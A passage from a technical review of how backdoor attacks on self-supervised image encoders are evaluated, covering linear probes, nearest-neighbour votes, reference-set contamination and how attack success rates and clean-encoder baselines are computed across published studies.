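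The schedules also differ between methods. The probes for MoCo v2 and MSF were trained for 40 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, while those for BYOL were trained for 500 epochs with Adam. BYOL had the highest average count in both rounds. The encoder may well be the reason, but the experiment does not rule out a contribution from the probe. The Noisy Alignment paper has a smaller version of the same problem, with 100 epochs for BYOL and 40 for the other three methods.

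That paper also repeated Saha and colleagues' attack on ImageNet-100 and reported a much higher ASR. For MoCo v2 it was 50.9%, whereas Saha and colleagues' average with 10% of the labels corresponds to about 12%, and their most successful target class to about 28%. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 67.9% against 61.6%. The repeat used 300 epochs of pre-training instead of 200 and normalised the features. Either change, or a different number of labels, could have raised the ASR, but the two papers don't contain enough information to tell which did.

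### Deeper classifiers and fine-tuned encoders

Some results that look like linear-probe results come from a different kind of classifier. For example, Li and colleagues tested CTRL with a two-layer network that had 128 hidden units. With the 512 features of a ResNet-18 as input and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as output, such a network has about 67,000 trainable parameters, compared with 5,130 for a linear probe.

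The extra layer matters most where there are no labelled data. In a made-up example with one feature, clean birds have the value 0, clean trucks 1 and triggered images 3. A linear classifier that labels the clean images correctly has a single boundary between 0 and 1, so it classifies every triggered image as a truck. A two-layer network can add a second boundary between 1 and 3, because there are no labelled images above 1 for it to misclassify. If truck is the target class, the ASR is 100% with the linear classifier and could be 100% or 0% with the network, depending on its initial weights.

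Unlike training a linear probe, fine-tuning also changes the encoder. Li and colleagues compared a frozen encoder with full fine-tuning at two trigger strengths, using SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also measured both settings on SimCLR encoders. Their attacker has no labels, so it has to find a group of similar images to poison, either by clustering or by a contrastive rule that selects images close to each other and far from the rest. They treat the class that receives the most triggered images as the target.

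| Attack and data | Classifier on the frozen encoder | Clean accuracy, frozen | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | ASR, frozen | ASR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, weaker trigger, CIFAR-10 | Two-layer | 80.6% | 84.4% | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| CTRL, stronger trigger, CIFAR-10 | Two-layer | 81.1% | 84.5% | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| Clustering, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 87.0% | 88.2% | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| Contrastive rule, CIFAR-10 | Linear | 86.4% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 70.4% |
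| Clustering, ImageNet-100 | Linear | 62.2% | 64.1% | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| Contrastive rule, ImageNet-100 | Linear | 61.5% | 64.5% | 74.5% | 24.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the choice between freezing and fine-tuning has a modest effect on CTRL, citing a difference of 2.2 points with the weaker trigger. With the stronger trigger, the difference is 14.6 points, which is not clearly modest. The smaller difference may also be mostly noise, because another experiment in the paper gives CTRL an ASR of 36% with the same dataset, pre-training method and weaker test trigger, compared with 67.3% in this experiment.

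The drops in Wang and colleagues' results are larger, especially on ImageNet-100. On that dataset, the clustering attack would succeed 40.3% of the time against a customer who freezes the encoder and 4.2% of the time against one who fine-tunes it. It is unclear why the backdoor survived fine-tuning better on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was ten times higher on CIFAR-10 (6% against 0.6%), and the trigger and the length of fine-tuning also differed.

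Clean accuracy rose by less than four points in every row, so it gives little indication of how much fine-tuning weakened the attack. A linear probe therefore cannot replace a test on a fine-tuned model. In these six comparisons, the probe would have overestimated the risk to a customer who fine-tunes, sometimes severely.

This also affects one of the best-known comparisons in Saha and colleagues' paper. The attack raised the average number of false positives only from 13 to 82 for a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. MoCo v2 had 461 with the same share of labels. But the masked autoencoder performed poorly with a linear classifier on 1% of the labels, so the team fine-tuned the whole model instead. The masked autoencoder also used a vision transformer, while MoCo v2 used a ResNet-18.

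Saha and colleagues say that the pre-training method and the fine-tuning could each explain the low count, and they leave the question open. The count is therefore not evidence that masked autoencoders resist the attack better than MoCo v2. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the MoCo v2 encoder on the same labelled images.

### Signs of a faulty probe

A probe can fail in ways that leave a plausible-looking ASR. The table lists four such failures and how an evaluator might notice them.

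| Failure | Signs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | The ASR changes when the evaluator draws different labelled images; accuracy on triggered images falls far below that of a clean encoder, but few of the errors go to the target class | Several random draws, then a larger labelled set |
| Under-trained probe | The loss is still falling at the end of training or remains close to ln K; clean accuracy improves with more epochs | Longer training, until clean accuracy and ASR both level off |
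| Unnormalised features | The loss jumps around or barely moves at a learning rate that works on another encoder; vector lengths differ widely | Retraining on normalised vectors |
| A "linear" result from a deeper classifier | The set-up mentions hidden units, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) or fine-tuning | Counting the trained parameters: a linear probe on d features has K(d + 1) |

Under-training can be hard to notice because clean accuracy may look fine long before the probe has converged. If the weights start at zero and the classes are the same size, the first gradient step on the full labelled set gives each class a weight vector proportional to the difference between its mean feature vector and the overall mean. At that stage, the probe compares an image's features with the average features of each class. Further training gives more weight to images that are hard to separate, which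 can rotate the decision boundary.

A constructed example shows how this can affect the ASR. Two trucks have the unnormalised feature vectors (1, 0) and (1, 4), and two birds have (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). After one step, the probe labels an image "truck" if its first feature plus twice its second is positive. It classifies all four clean images correctly. If truck is the target class and the encoder maps every triggered image to (−0.5, 1), the sum is 1.5, so the probe labels them all "truck" and the ASR is 100%.

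Without weight decay, longer training turns the boundary towards the one with the widest gap between the two classes. That boundary depends only on the first feature, which is positive for trucks and negative for birds. Clean accuracy on the four images stays at 100% throughout, but the triggered images now count as birds, so the ASR is 0%.

For this reason an evaluator should track both measures during training and continue until both are stable. The learning rate and other settings should still be chosen by clean accuracy on separate validation images, before anyone looks at the ASR. Otherwise the evaluator could, even unintentionally, pick settings that make an attack look strong or a defence look effective. The encoder checkpoint should also be chosen before anyone looks at the ASR. The Noisy Alignment paper, for example, reports its results at the end of pre-training by default, rather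 than at the checkpoint where they looked best.

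## Running nearest-neighbour classification on the pre-training data

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to train, so an evaluator cannot under-train it or choose a bad learning rate. Its result depends on the reference set, the labelled images whose feature vectors are used to classify each test image. If these images come from poisoned pre-training data, the classifier can show a successful attack even if the encoder places triggered images far from the target class.

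### The procedure

1. Collect the reference set. This is often the pre-training data with its labels restored.
2. Freeze the encoder and run each reference image through it, without the random crops and colour changes of pre-training.
3. Divide each feature vector by its length and store it with the image's label.
4. Encode and normalise a test image in the same way, then multiply its vector with every stored vector. Since all the vectors have length 1, each product is a cosine similarity.
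5. Keep the k stored images with the highest similarities and let them vote on the label.
6. Classify all the clean test images for the clean accuracy, and triggered copies of those from non-target classes for the attack success rate (ASR).

In the simplest vote, every neighbour counts once and the most common label wins. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) analyses this version. A weighted vote gives closer neighbours more influence. For a test image with the normalised vector z, the score of class c is

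S_c(z) = Σᵢ exp(z · zᵢ / τ), summed over the neighbours i with label c

Here zᵢ is the normalised vector of neighbour i, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. With τ = 0.1, a neighbour counts about 2.7 times as much as one whose similarity is lower by 0.1, and about 148 times as much as one whose similarity is lower by 0.5. Raising τ makes the weights more equal, until the result matches the simple count. At a very low τ, the predicted class is the label of the nearest image.

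Wu and colleagues used 200 neighbours, while Caron and colleagues mostly did best with 20. *MoCo*, a code release for CIFAR-10, includes a "kNN monitor" with defaults of k = 200 and τ = 0.1. Its contrastive loss has a separate temperature, also 0.1 by default. Changing the loss temperature produces a different encoder, while changing τ affects only the vote, so a paper that reports "temperature 0.1" should specify which temperature that is.

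A low temperature can also cause numerical overflow. With τ = 0.1, a neighbour with similarity 1 has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The common 16-bit format can hold numbers only up to 65,504, so the sum of three such weights overflows. Switching to 32 bits avoids the problem at this temperature. Subtracting the highest similarity from every similarity before computing the weights also works. This divides every class's score by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same.

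### Choosing the layer and the number of neighbours

Many methods discard auxiliary layers, often called a projector, after pre-training. In the CTRL experiments, Li and colleagues attached a projector with 128 outputs to a ResNet-18, whose feature vector has 512 numbers. Both vectors are available during pre-training, and a monitor can easily use the wrong one. A customer who downloads the encoder gets only the 512-number vectors, so the nearest-neighbour classifier should compare those.

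In a constructed example, the encoder's output and the projector's output give opposite results. Suppose the encoder maps trucks to (1, 0), birds to (0, 1) and a triggered bird to (0.6, 0.8). The triggered bird's similarity is 0.6 to trucks and 0.8 to birds, so it is classified as a bird. If the projector halves the second coordinate, the triggered bird becomes (0.6, 0.4). After normalisation, its similarity is 0.83 to trucks and 0.55 to birds, so it is classified as a truck. With truck as the target class, the ASR is 0% on the encoder's output and 100% on the projector's.

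The number of neighbours, k, has to suit the size of the classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 200 neighbours can easily all come from the correct one. If an evaluator stores only 50 images per class, at least 150 of the 200 neighbours come from wrong classes. In an unweighted vote, the correct class then gets at most 50 votes, and another class can tie with it. A smaller k solves this, and a low temperature reduces the effect of distant neighbours.

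Unequal class sizes are another source of error. Suppose the reference set has 1,300 birds and 650 trucks, and the same fraction of each class lies near a test image. Among 200 neighbours, about 133 will be birds and 67 will be trucks, only because the set contains more birds. Storing the same number of images from each class prevents this. If that would discard too many images, the evaluator can instead divide each class's score by its number of reference images, although this makes the scores of very small classes erratic.

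### Tracking both scores during pre-training

Because the nearest-neighbour vote needs no training, an evaluator can measure clean accuracy and ASR repeatedly during pre-training. On CIFAR-10, each measurement involves encoding 50,000 reference images, 10,000 clean test images and 9,000 triggered ones. An epoch of pre-training with two views per image encodes 100,000 views and also computes gradients. If computing gradients takes twice as long as encoding, each measurement takes a little under a quarter as long as an epoch, so measuring every ten epochs would add just over 2% to pre-training time.

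Such curves can show whether an attack needs a fully trained encoder. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) reports a test of Saha and colleagues' type of attack on ImageNet-100, with 0.5% poisoning and "laptop" and "goose" as target classes. The researchers stopped pre-training after different numbers of epochs, fine-tuned on clean labelled data and counted false positives. Up to about 40 epochs, the attack grew stronger as the model became more accurate. After that, attack strength and accuracy were less closely related, but the number of false positives stayed at a similar level. The researchers concluded that a defender who trains a model to study the backdoor can stop before the model converges.

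This conclusion may not apply to other attacks. A short run could overstate the final effect of CorruptEncoder, whose ASR often peaks early, and understate that of BLTO. When Dai and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs, BLTO's ASR levelled off only after epoch 500. On ImageNet-100, BLTO and Noisy Alignment fluctuated noticeably during training, so a score from one checkpoint could be several points too high or too low.

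Li and colleagues also tested CTRL after different amounts of pre-training, but only from 600 to 1,000 epochs. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.9% and the ASR stayed above 75%. The backdoor evidently survives long training, but measurements that start at epoch 600 would miss an early peak. The BYOL results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues say that the ASR dipped slightly and then stayed above 80%, whereas their main results give 61.9% for BYOL on the same dataset. They do not explain the difference, which could come from variation between runs or a change in the settings.

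In their later study of defences, Li and colleagues found that supervised and contrastive backdoors develop differently during training. Results from supervised classifiers are therefore little help in deciding when during training to measure a self-supervised encoder.

Repeated readings would be especially useful in federated learning, where several clients train on their own images and a server combines their models after each round. In *IPBA*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated five clients, one of them malicious, for 200 rounds and varied how often the malicious client attacked. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 96.1% with an attack in every round to 77.2% with one in every 16. The ASR might rise after each attack and decline until the next, so the final figure might depend on when the last attack took place. The paper does not give the round-by-round scores needed to check this.

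In a real federated system, the server could not run the vote on the pre-training data because the images never leave the clients, so it would need its own reference set. A researcher who simulates all the clients has access to every image and can leave out the malicious client's.

### Poisoned images among the voters

A nearest-neighbour classifier trains only by storing labelled vectors, so poisoned images in its reference set have the same effect as poisoned images in a probe's labelled set. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* treats such poisoning as a backdoor attack on the classifier itself. Even if the encoder has no backdoor, an attacker can add triggered examples with the desired label to the stored images, so that test images with the same trigger receive that label.

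An evaluator who restores the labels of poisoned pre-training data can recreate this attack by accident. The roughly 650 triggered images of Saha and colleagues keep their original label, which is the target. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 1% is 500 such images. If k is 200, both sets have more poisoned images than there are neighbours in the vote. The 200 nearest neighbours of a triggered bird may then all be trucks with the same trigger, so the bird is classified as a truck even if the encoder places it far from every clean truck.

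The original dataset has no labels for the composite images that CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment create. If the evaluation code labels these images as the target class, they can cause the same error. Leaving them out of the reference set avoids it.

Nearest-neighbour classification with a contaminated reference set is mainly a test of whether triggered images resemble one another. To change the labels a customer's classifier gives, they must also resemble clean images of the target class, or at least fall on that class's side of the boundary. The 2026 results of Dai and colleagues suggest that these two properties can differ greatly. When they applied their watermark measure to SimCLR feature vectors on CIFAR-10, the trigger raised the average similarity by 0.157 for SSL-Backdoor and 0.125 for BLTO. SSL-Backdoor thus drew the triggered images together slightly more, but its ASR was at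 most 39%, compared with 90.8% for BLTO.

Two other experiments indicate that triggered images can form a group of their own. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised classifier on images with the CTRL trigger and reached an ASR of 100%. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, triggered images and clean images of the target class formed clearly separate groups, although the classifier gave them the same label. With SimCLR, the two groups overlapped. Wang and colleagues plotted features from BADFSS, an earlier federated attack, and found one cluster of clean images and another of triggered ones. Plots of this kind can distort distances, so they don't prove that a nearest-neighbour vote would go wrong, but they suggest that an evaluator should not assume that triggered images always lie among clean images of the target class.

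### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the target class is "truck", and 500 trucks in the reference set carry the trigger. The encoder gives a triggered bird a similarity of 0.9 to each of these trucks, 0.3 to every clean bird and 0.1 to all other images, including clean trucks. This means the encoder responds strongly to the trigger but does not associate it with trucks. A similarity of 0.9 among triggered images is not extreme, since Feng and colleagues measured an average of 0.99 on a backdoored encoder.

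The vote uses k = 200. The table shows the result as the evaluator removes poisoned images from the reference set.

| Poisoned trucks left | Neighbours of the triggered bird | Simple count | Weighted vote, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 poisoned trucks | Truck, 200 to 0 | Truck, about 1,621,000 to 0 |
| 50 | 50 poisoned trucks, 150 birds | Bird, 150 to 50 | Truck, about 405,000 to 3,000 |
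| 1 | 1 poisoned truck, 199 birds | Bird, 199 to 1 | Truck, about 8,100 to 4,000 |
| 0 | 200 birds | Bird, 200 to 0 | Bird, about 4,000 to 0 |

The last two columns differ because of the weights. A poisoned truck has a weight of e⁹, or about 8,100, and a bird has a weight of e³, or about 20. Each poisoned truck counts as much as roughly 400 birds, and a single one is enough to win the weighted vote. After removing 450 of the 500 poisoned images, an evaluator would report an ASR of 0% for images like this one using the simple count, but 100% using the weighted vote.

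A higher temperature makes the weighted vote less sensitive to the remaining poisoned images. With 50 of them left, "truck" still wins at τ = 0.5, by about 302 to 273, but loses at τ = 1, by about 123 to 202. The result also depends on the number of neighbours. At k = 20, all the neighbours come from the 50 remaining trucks, so even the simple count gives "truck". The evaluator would have to remove at least 491 of the 500 poisoned images for a simple count of 20 to give "bird".

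The simple count offers some protection if most of the neighbours are clean. Suppose that, on a clean reference set, all 200 neighbours have the correct label. Adding m poisoned images can replace at most m of them, so the correct class keeps at least 200 − m votes and wins as long as m is below 100. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* derives lower bounds on accuracy for this kind of vote. But my bound assumes that the feature vectors stay the same. If the encoder was also pre-trained on the poisoned images, every vector may have changed.

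Suppose a second encoder gives the triggered bird a similarity of 0.6 to clean trucks, with everything else unchanged. Unlike the first, this encoder associates the trigger with the target class. If the reference set contains all 500 poisoned trucks, nearest-neighbour classification labels the bird "truck" for both encoders, by 200 votes to none. If the reference set is fully clean, it labels the bird "bird" for the first encoder and "truck" for the second. Only the clean set shows which encoder would put a customer with clean labelled images at risk.

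### Preparing a clean reference set

Removing the poisoned images, the most obvious solution, can leave the target class too small. In the experiment of Saha and colleagues, the target class would shrink to about 650 images, while every other class kept about 1,300. It would then receive fewer votes because of its size, as in the earlier example with birds and trucks, and the measured ASR could be too low.

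A researcher who created the poisoned data can usually restore the class to full size by replacing each triggered image with its original. Otherwise, the evaluator can reduce the other classes to 650 images each. A third option is to set aside labelled images before poisoning and use only these as the reference set, much as Wang and colleagues did for their linear classifier in the 2024 study of unlabelled poisoning.

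The reference set should not overlap with the test set either. In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues trained the classifier by default on 50 test images per class. They describe measuring accuracy and ASR on the full test set and do not mention excluding those images. If they did not exclude them, the classifier had already seen 5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, half in CIFAR-100 and all 5,000 in ImageNet-100.

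Test images that are also in the reference set could make an encoder look more accurate and less vulnerable than it is. In a nearest-neighbour vote, a clean test image matches its own copy with a similarity of 1, which inflates clean accuracy. A triggered test image may have its clean original among its nearest neighbours, and the original's vote for the correct class can lower the ASR.

To check for contamination, an evaluator can record every neighbour and count how many carry the trigger. The evaluator can also run the vote with both the poisoned and the clean reference set. If the ASR is much higher with the poisoned set, matches between triggered images account for the difference. Plotting both ASRs during pre-training would show whether the encoder starts to group triggered images before it moves them towards the target class.

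A poisoned reference set is still appropriate in one case, when an organisation collects images from the web, labels them and searches them by similarity without noticing the poison. Its system would contain the triggered images, so a vote that includes them would estimate the risk correctly. The result would apply to the encoder and the stored images together, not to a customer who uses the same encoder with clean images.

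### Which backdoor studies use the vote

None of the four studies in the table attributes an ASR to a nearest-neighbour vote. Three describe another kind of classifier, and one does not name its classifier.

| Study | Classifier behind the ASR | Labelled images | Scores during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CTRL | Two-layer network | 50 per class from the test set | From 600 to 1,000 epochs |
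| *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* | Classifier fine-tuned on a downstream task | Clean data | After different numbers of epochs |
| Wang and colleagues, IPBA | Two-layer network on a frozen encoder | A small labelled set from the downstream task | None |
| Dai and colleagues | Not named | Not disclosed | Throughout 600 epochs |

In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues searched for nearest neighbours only to calculate the entanglement ratio, which is the average share of a triggered image's neighbours that belong to the target class. They drew those neighbours from augmented copies of clean images, so this measurement avoids the contamination problem.

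The code release from Li and colleagues is less clear. Its README has one command for training a clean model and another for testing the backdoor, and both run the same training script for 800 epochs. Below the commands, the README lists "SimSiam", "Defense", "Linear Evaluation" and "Test and find bugs" without a heading or instructions. This appears to be a list of unfinished work. If linear evaluation is unfinished, the training script would need another way to calculate an ASR, and a nearest-neighbour monitor would be a natural choice. This is a guess, because the README doesn't mention a nearest-neighbour vote, a value for k or a reference set.

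The commands also differ from the settings in the paper. For SimCLR, they use a learning rate of 0.06 and a trigger strength of 100. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.5 and a trigger strength of 50 for the poisoned images, and uses 100 only for testing. Anyone who runs the commands unchanged should therefore not expect to reproduce the published ASR, and should check the code to see which classifier produces the score.

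Dai and colleagues do not say what any reference set contained either. If their encoder-level figures come from a nearest-neighbour vote, the neighbours could have come from the pre-training images. In their accuracy comparison, pre-training used 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. A poisoning rate of 1% would put 400 triggered images among them, twice the number needed to fill a 200-neighbour vote. The ASRs of nearly 100% for Noisy Alignment could then partly reflect matches between triggered images. This explanation would not apply if the neighbours came from a clean labelled set, or if the classifier was a linear probe trained on one.

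## Computing attack success and the baselines it needs

An evaluator can count the triggered images that a probe or nearest-neighbour vote assigns to the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is this count divided by a denominator that varies between papers. The rate also needs a baseline, because even without a backdoor a few triggered images would be assigned to the target class, and with some triggers most might be.

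### The formula and the images it leaves out

Let x₁, …, x_N be the test images, yᵢ the true class of xᵢ, t the target class and T(xᵢ) the image with the trigger added. For the full model h, which consists of the encoder and the attached classifier,

ASR = (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t and h(T(xᵢ)) = t) / (number of images with yᵢ ≠ t)

The condition yᵢ ≠ t excludes images of the target class from both counts, because if the target is "truck", a classifier that labels a triggered truck "truck" is correct.

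Some definitions lack this condition. Jia and colleagues define the ASR as the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class, whatever their true class. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, the paper that introduced BLTO, use a similar definition. Suppose target-class images make up a share π of the test set, and the classifier still recognises a share r of them when they carry the trigger. The rate over all images is then

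ASR_all = (1 − π) · ASR + π · r

The two rates differ by π(r − ASR). On a balanced set of ten classes, π is 0.1, so including the target class can raise the rate by as much as 10 percentage points. With a hundred classes, the most it can add is 1 point. The table assumes r = 1.

| ASR without target-class images | With them, ten classes | With them, a hundred classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
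| 30% | 37% | 30.7% |
| 90% | 91% | 90.1% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

Including target-class images hardly changes the ASR of a successful attack, but it can account for most of a low ASR. For encoders without a backdoor, Sun and colleagues report ASRs of 10.0% to 10.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% to 1.1% on two datasets with a hundred classes. These are the values to expect if the target class was included and the trigger did nothing, because a classifier assigns an average of 1/K of the images to each of K classes, however accurate it is. If target-class images are excluded, the average ASR over all possible targets is (1 − a)/(K − 1), where a is the accuracy on a balanced test set. For Sun and colleagues' clean SimCLR encoder, which has 90.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this average is 1.1%.

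An ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from a classifier that guesses at random or, if the test images included the target class, from an accurate one that ignores the trigger.

### Converting counts into rates

With probes trained on 1% of the labels, Saha and colleagues counted an average of 1,442 false positives for the backdoored BYOL encoders. That is an ASR of 29% on the 4,950 non-target images. The averages for MoCo v2 and MSF correspond to ASRs of 9.3% and 16.8%.

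Comparing raw counts from test sets of different sizes can make a less successful attack look more successful. An attack on MoCo v2 on the full ImageNet, with "Rottweiler" as the target, produced 1,013 false positives, more than twice the ImageNet-100 average. But the full validation set has 49,950 images of other classes, so the ASR was only 2.0%.

The CTRL paper may contain a mistake of this kind. Li and colleagues write in the introduction that Saha and colleagues' attack succeeds at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100. Its averages for MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF are all far higher. The 2% figure matches the result on the full ImageNet and may come from there.

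### The spread across ten targets

The average for BYOL is 29%, but individual results range from 289 to 3,682 false positives, or 6% to 74%. The table converts the counts to percentages for all ten pairs of target class and trigger, again with 1% of the labels.

| Target class | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 9.3% | 19.5% | 0.3% |
| Tabby cat | 29.9% | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| Ambulance | 2.1% | 18.5% | 50.9% |
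| Pickup truck | 1.9% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Laptop | 10.6% | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| Goose | 7.1% | 53.2% | 12.3% |
| Pirate ship | 9.4% | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Gas mask | 4.7% | 74.4% | 26.4% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 4.9% | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| American lobster | 13.2% | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| Mean | 9.3% | 29.1% | 16.8% |

As with PoisonedEncoder, testing a single target could have been misleading. The ranking of the methods also changes with the target, with BYOL having the highest ASR for seven targets and MSF for the other three. MSF's ASR is almost three times BYOL's with the ambulance but close to zero with the tabby cat.

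An evaluator with a fixed budget learns more from testing another target than from adding test images, although each target requires another pre-training run. For a single encoder with an ASR of 29%, the standard error from sampling 4,950 images is about 0.6 points, whereas the standard deviation across the ten BYOL results is about 22 points. The mean of all ten has an approximate 95% interval from 14% to 45%.

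The target class may not explain the whole spread, because each class had its own trigger and its own pre-training run. To separate these effects, an evaluator could test several triggers on the same class and repeat some runs with different random seeds. It also helps to compare two attacks on the same targets and look at the difference for each target. Sun and colleagues compared attacks on shared targets, but used only one per dataset: "truck" for CIFAR-10, "apple" for CIFAR-100 and "nautilus" for ImageNet-100.

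### The clean-encoder baseline

The clean-encoder baseline is the ASR of the same trigger on an encoder without a backdoor. The test images and the type of classifier stay the same, but the evaluator must refit the classifier because separately trained encoders can map the same image to quite different feature values.

Jia and colleagues reported this baseline in 2021. They pre-trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, inserted a backdoor, and used the encoder's features to train a classifier with two hidden layers on STL-10. The ASR was 99.73%, compared with 10.38% for the original encoder. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of the image. Without the backdoor, it evidently did little to make the classifier label images as trucks.

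Much of the 10.38% probably comes from actual trucks. The classifier on the clean encoder was 76.1% accurate. If it recognised triggered trucks at that rate, they would contribute 7.6 points, and the ASR over the other nine classes would be about 3%.

The baselines were much higher on SVHN, at 37.5% and 46.1%, depending on the pre-training data. Jia and colleagues explain that the dataset is unbalanced and that their target, the digit "one", is its most common class. A classifier trained on such data tends to choose that class when its confidence is low. Their ASR definition also counts pictures that really show a one, and excluding them would remove that part of the baseline. Without a baseline, a reader could mistake either effect for a partly successful attack.

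Baselines also differ between targets within one dataset. On the clean BYOL encoder of Saha and colleagues, the patch produced between 2 and 126 false positives, depending on the target. The highest count was for the vacuum cleaner. The backdoored encoder produced 289 for that target, so about 44% of them could have occurred without the attack. For the gas mask, the clean encoder produced 70 and the backdoored one 3,682. The paper reports an average of 15.4 for the clean encoder, but the ten counts add up to 315, which gives an average of 31.5.

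### Triggers that work without a backdoor

An optimised trigger may resemble the target class, whereas a white square doesn't look particularly like a truck. For BLTO, Sun and colleagues train a generator that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The generator learns to move an image's feature vector towards those of target-class images, while a second network imitates the victim's pre-training. When the target class was "nautilus", the pattern looked somewhat like tentacles. A trigger that moves images towards the target class in the second network's feature space may do the same in other encoders, including clean ones.

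*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that BLTO reached an ASR of about 99% on backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders, but that its triggers also reached 80–90% without backdoor training. The paper therefore adds a corrected score, BLTO-N.

The paper gives no formula for the correction, which it describes as normalising BLTO's ASR by the ASR of the uninfected model. With MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, the correction lowered the score from 99.1% to 13.1%. If the correction is a subtraction, the clean encoder's ASR was 86.0%, and the clean-encoder ASRs for all four pre-training methods were between 81.4% and 90.3%, which fits the stated range. The correction cannot be a plain ratio, because dividing 99.1% by a rate of at most 100% gives at least 0.99. Subtraction is the simplest reading, but dividing the difference by the backdoored encoder's ASR would give nearly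 the same CIFAR-10 scores.

Let A be the ASR on the backdoored encoder and B the ASR on the clean one. Three ways to compare them are

difference = A − B

ratio = A / B

rescaled excess = (A − B) / (1 − B)

The first row of the table is a constructed example close to BLTO's results. The others use the published figures discussed above.

| Case | A | B | Difference | Ratio | Rescaled excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
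| Constructed example | 99% | 85% | 14 points | 1.16 | 93% |
| BadEncoder on STL-10 | 99.7% | 10.4% | 89.4 points | 9.6 | 99.7% |
| Saha and colleagues, BYOL, ten targets | 29.1% | 0.6% | 28.5 points | 46 | 29% |
| Saha and colleagues, BYOL, vacuum cleaner | 5.8% | 2.5% | 3.3 points | 2.3 | 3% |

The difference is the net share of test images that the backdoor adds to the attacker's successes. It cannot exceed 1 − B, so if a trigger already works 85% of the time without the backdoor, the backdoor can add at most 15 percentage points.

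The rescaled excess accounts for this ceiling by giving the smallest possible share of the clean encoder's failures that the backdoor turned into successes. In the constructed example, the trigger fails on 15% of images with the clean encoder and on 1% with the backdoored one. The backdoor must therefore have turned at least 14/15 of the clean encoder's failures, or 93%, into successes. When B is close to 100%, the measure depends on very few images, so small errors in A or B can change it greatly.

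The ratio is the least useful of the three. Because the BYOL baseline is close to zero, the ratio ranks the BYOL attack, which fails on most images, far above BadEncoder, which almost never fails.

The Noisy Alignment paper compares BLTO and Noisy Alignment using four pre-training methods on two datasets, and which attack wins also depends on the measure. By uncorrected ASR, BLTO wins five of the eight comparisons, including all four on CIFAR-10. With the corrected scores, Noisy Alignment wins all eight. But if the correction is a subtraction, BLTO's rescaled excess on CIFAR-10 would be between 92% and 95%, still higher than Noisy Alignment's 73–86%. The results table also corrects only BLTO. A patch trigger probably has a much lower baseline, but a fair comparison would correct both attacks.

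No single corrected score can replace A and B. A user whose images an attacker can alter faces the full 99% attack success rate, whatever the cause. Working out what the poisoned pre-training data contributed also requires the 85%.

It is unclear whether BLTO's original triggers have such a high baseline. Sun and colleagues report 10% for clean encoders, which would contradict a high baseline if they added the BLTO trigger to those test images, but they do not say which trigger they used. They also used a nearest-neighbour vote with clean reference images by default, whereas the Noisy Alignment paper used a linear probe.

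Another of their experiments suggests the trigger does not work on every encoder. When they changed the temperature of SimCLR's loss to 0.1, the ASR on a poisoned encoder was only 10.2%. This evidence is weak because none of the four temperatures they tried reproduced their main SimCLR result of 91.3%. Running one BLTO generator on the same clean encoder with both classifiers would show whether the trigger or the classifier explains the conflict.

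### Damage and redirection

A trigger can make the classifier miss an image's correct class (damage) and can make it predict the target class (redirection), but the attack success rate (ASR) measures only redirection.

A trigger patch can lower accuracy even without a backdoor, if only because it covers part of the picture. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, the patch lowered the accuracy of clean encoders from 49.9% to 47.0% for MoCo v2 and from 60.0% to 53.2% for BYOL. On the backdoored encoders, average accuracy fell from 50.1% to 42.5% for MoCo v2 and from 61.6% to 38.9% for BYOL. To isolate the damage from the backdoor, an evaluator should compare the clean and backdoored encoders' accuracy on triggered images. The gap is 4.5 points for MoCo v2 and 14.3 for BYOL.

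In the MSF experiment with "Rottweiler", the backdoor lowered accuracy on triggered images but sent hardly any of them to the target class. This can happen even when the probe has more labels. With MSF and "tabby cat", a probe trained on 10% of the labels reached 62.2% accuracy on triggered images with the clean encoder and 40.0% with the backdoored one. The difference is about 1,100 images, but only 156 images in total went to the target class, an ASR of 3.2%.

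Saha and colleagues also ran an attack with no target, for which ASR cannot be computed. They put a trigger on a random 5% of the training images, drawn from all classes, and did this for each of five triggers. Average accuracy on triggered images was 46.6% with the clean encoder and 41.7% with the backdoored ones. One trigger caused most of the drop, lowering accuracy from 46.5% to 30.6%, while another had no measurable effect.

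Triggered images that miss the target class may still get a label that serves the attacker. In the Rottweiler test on the full ImageNet, dog breeds attracted the most triggered images. The ASR of 2.0% treats a label such as "Doberman" as a failure, even though it would satisfy an attacker who only wants the images to be classified as dogs.

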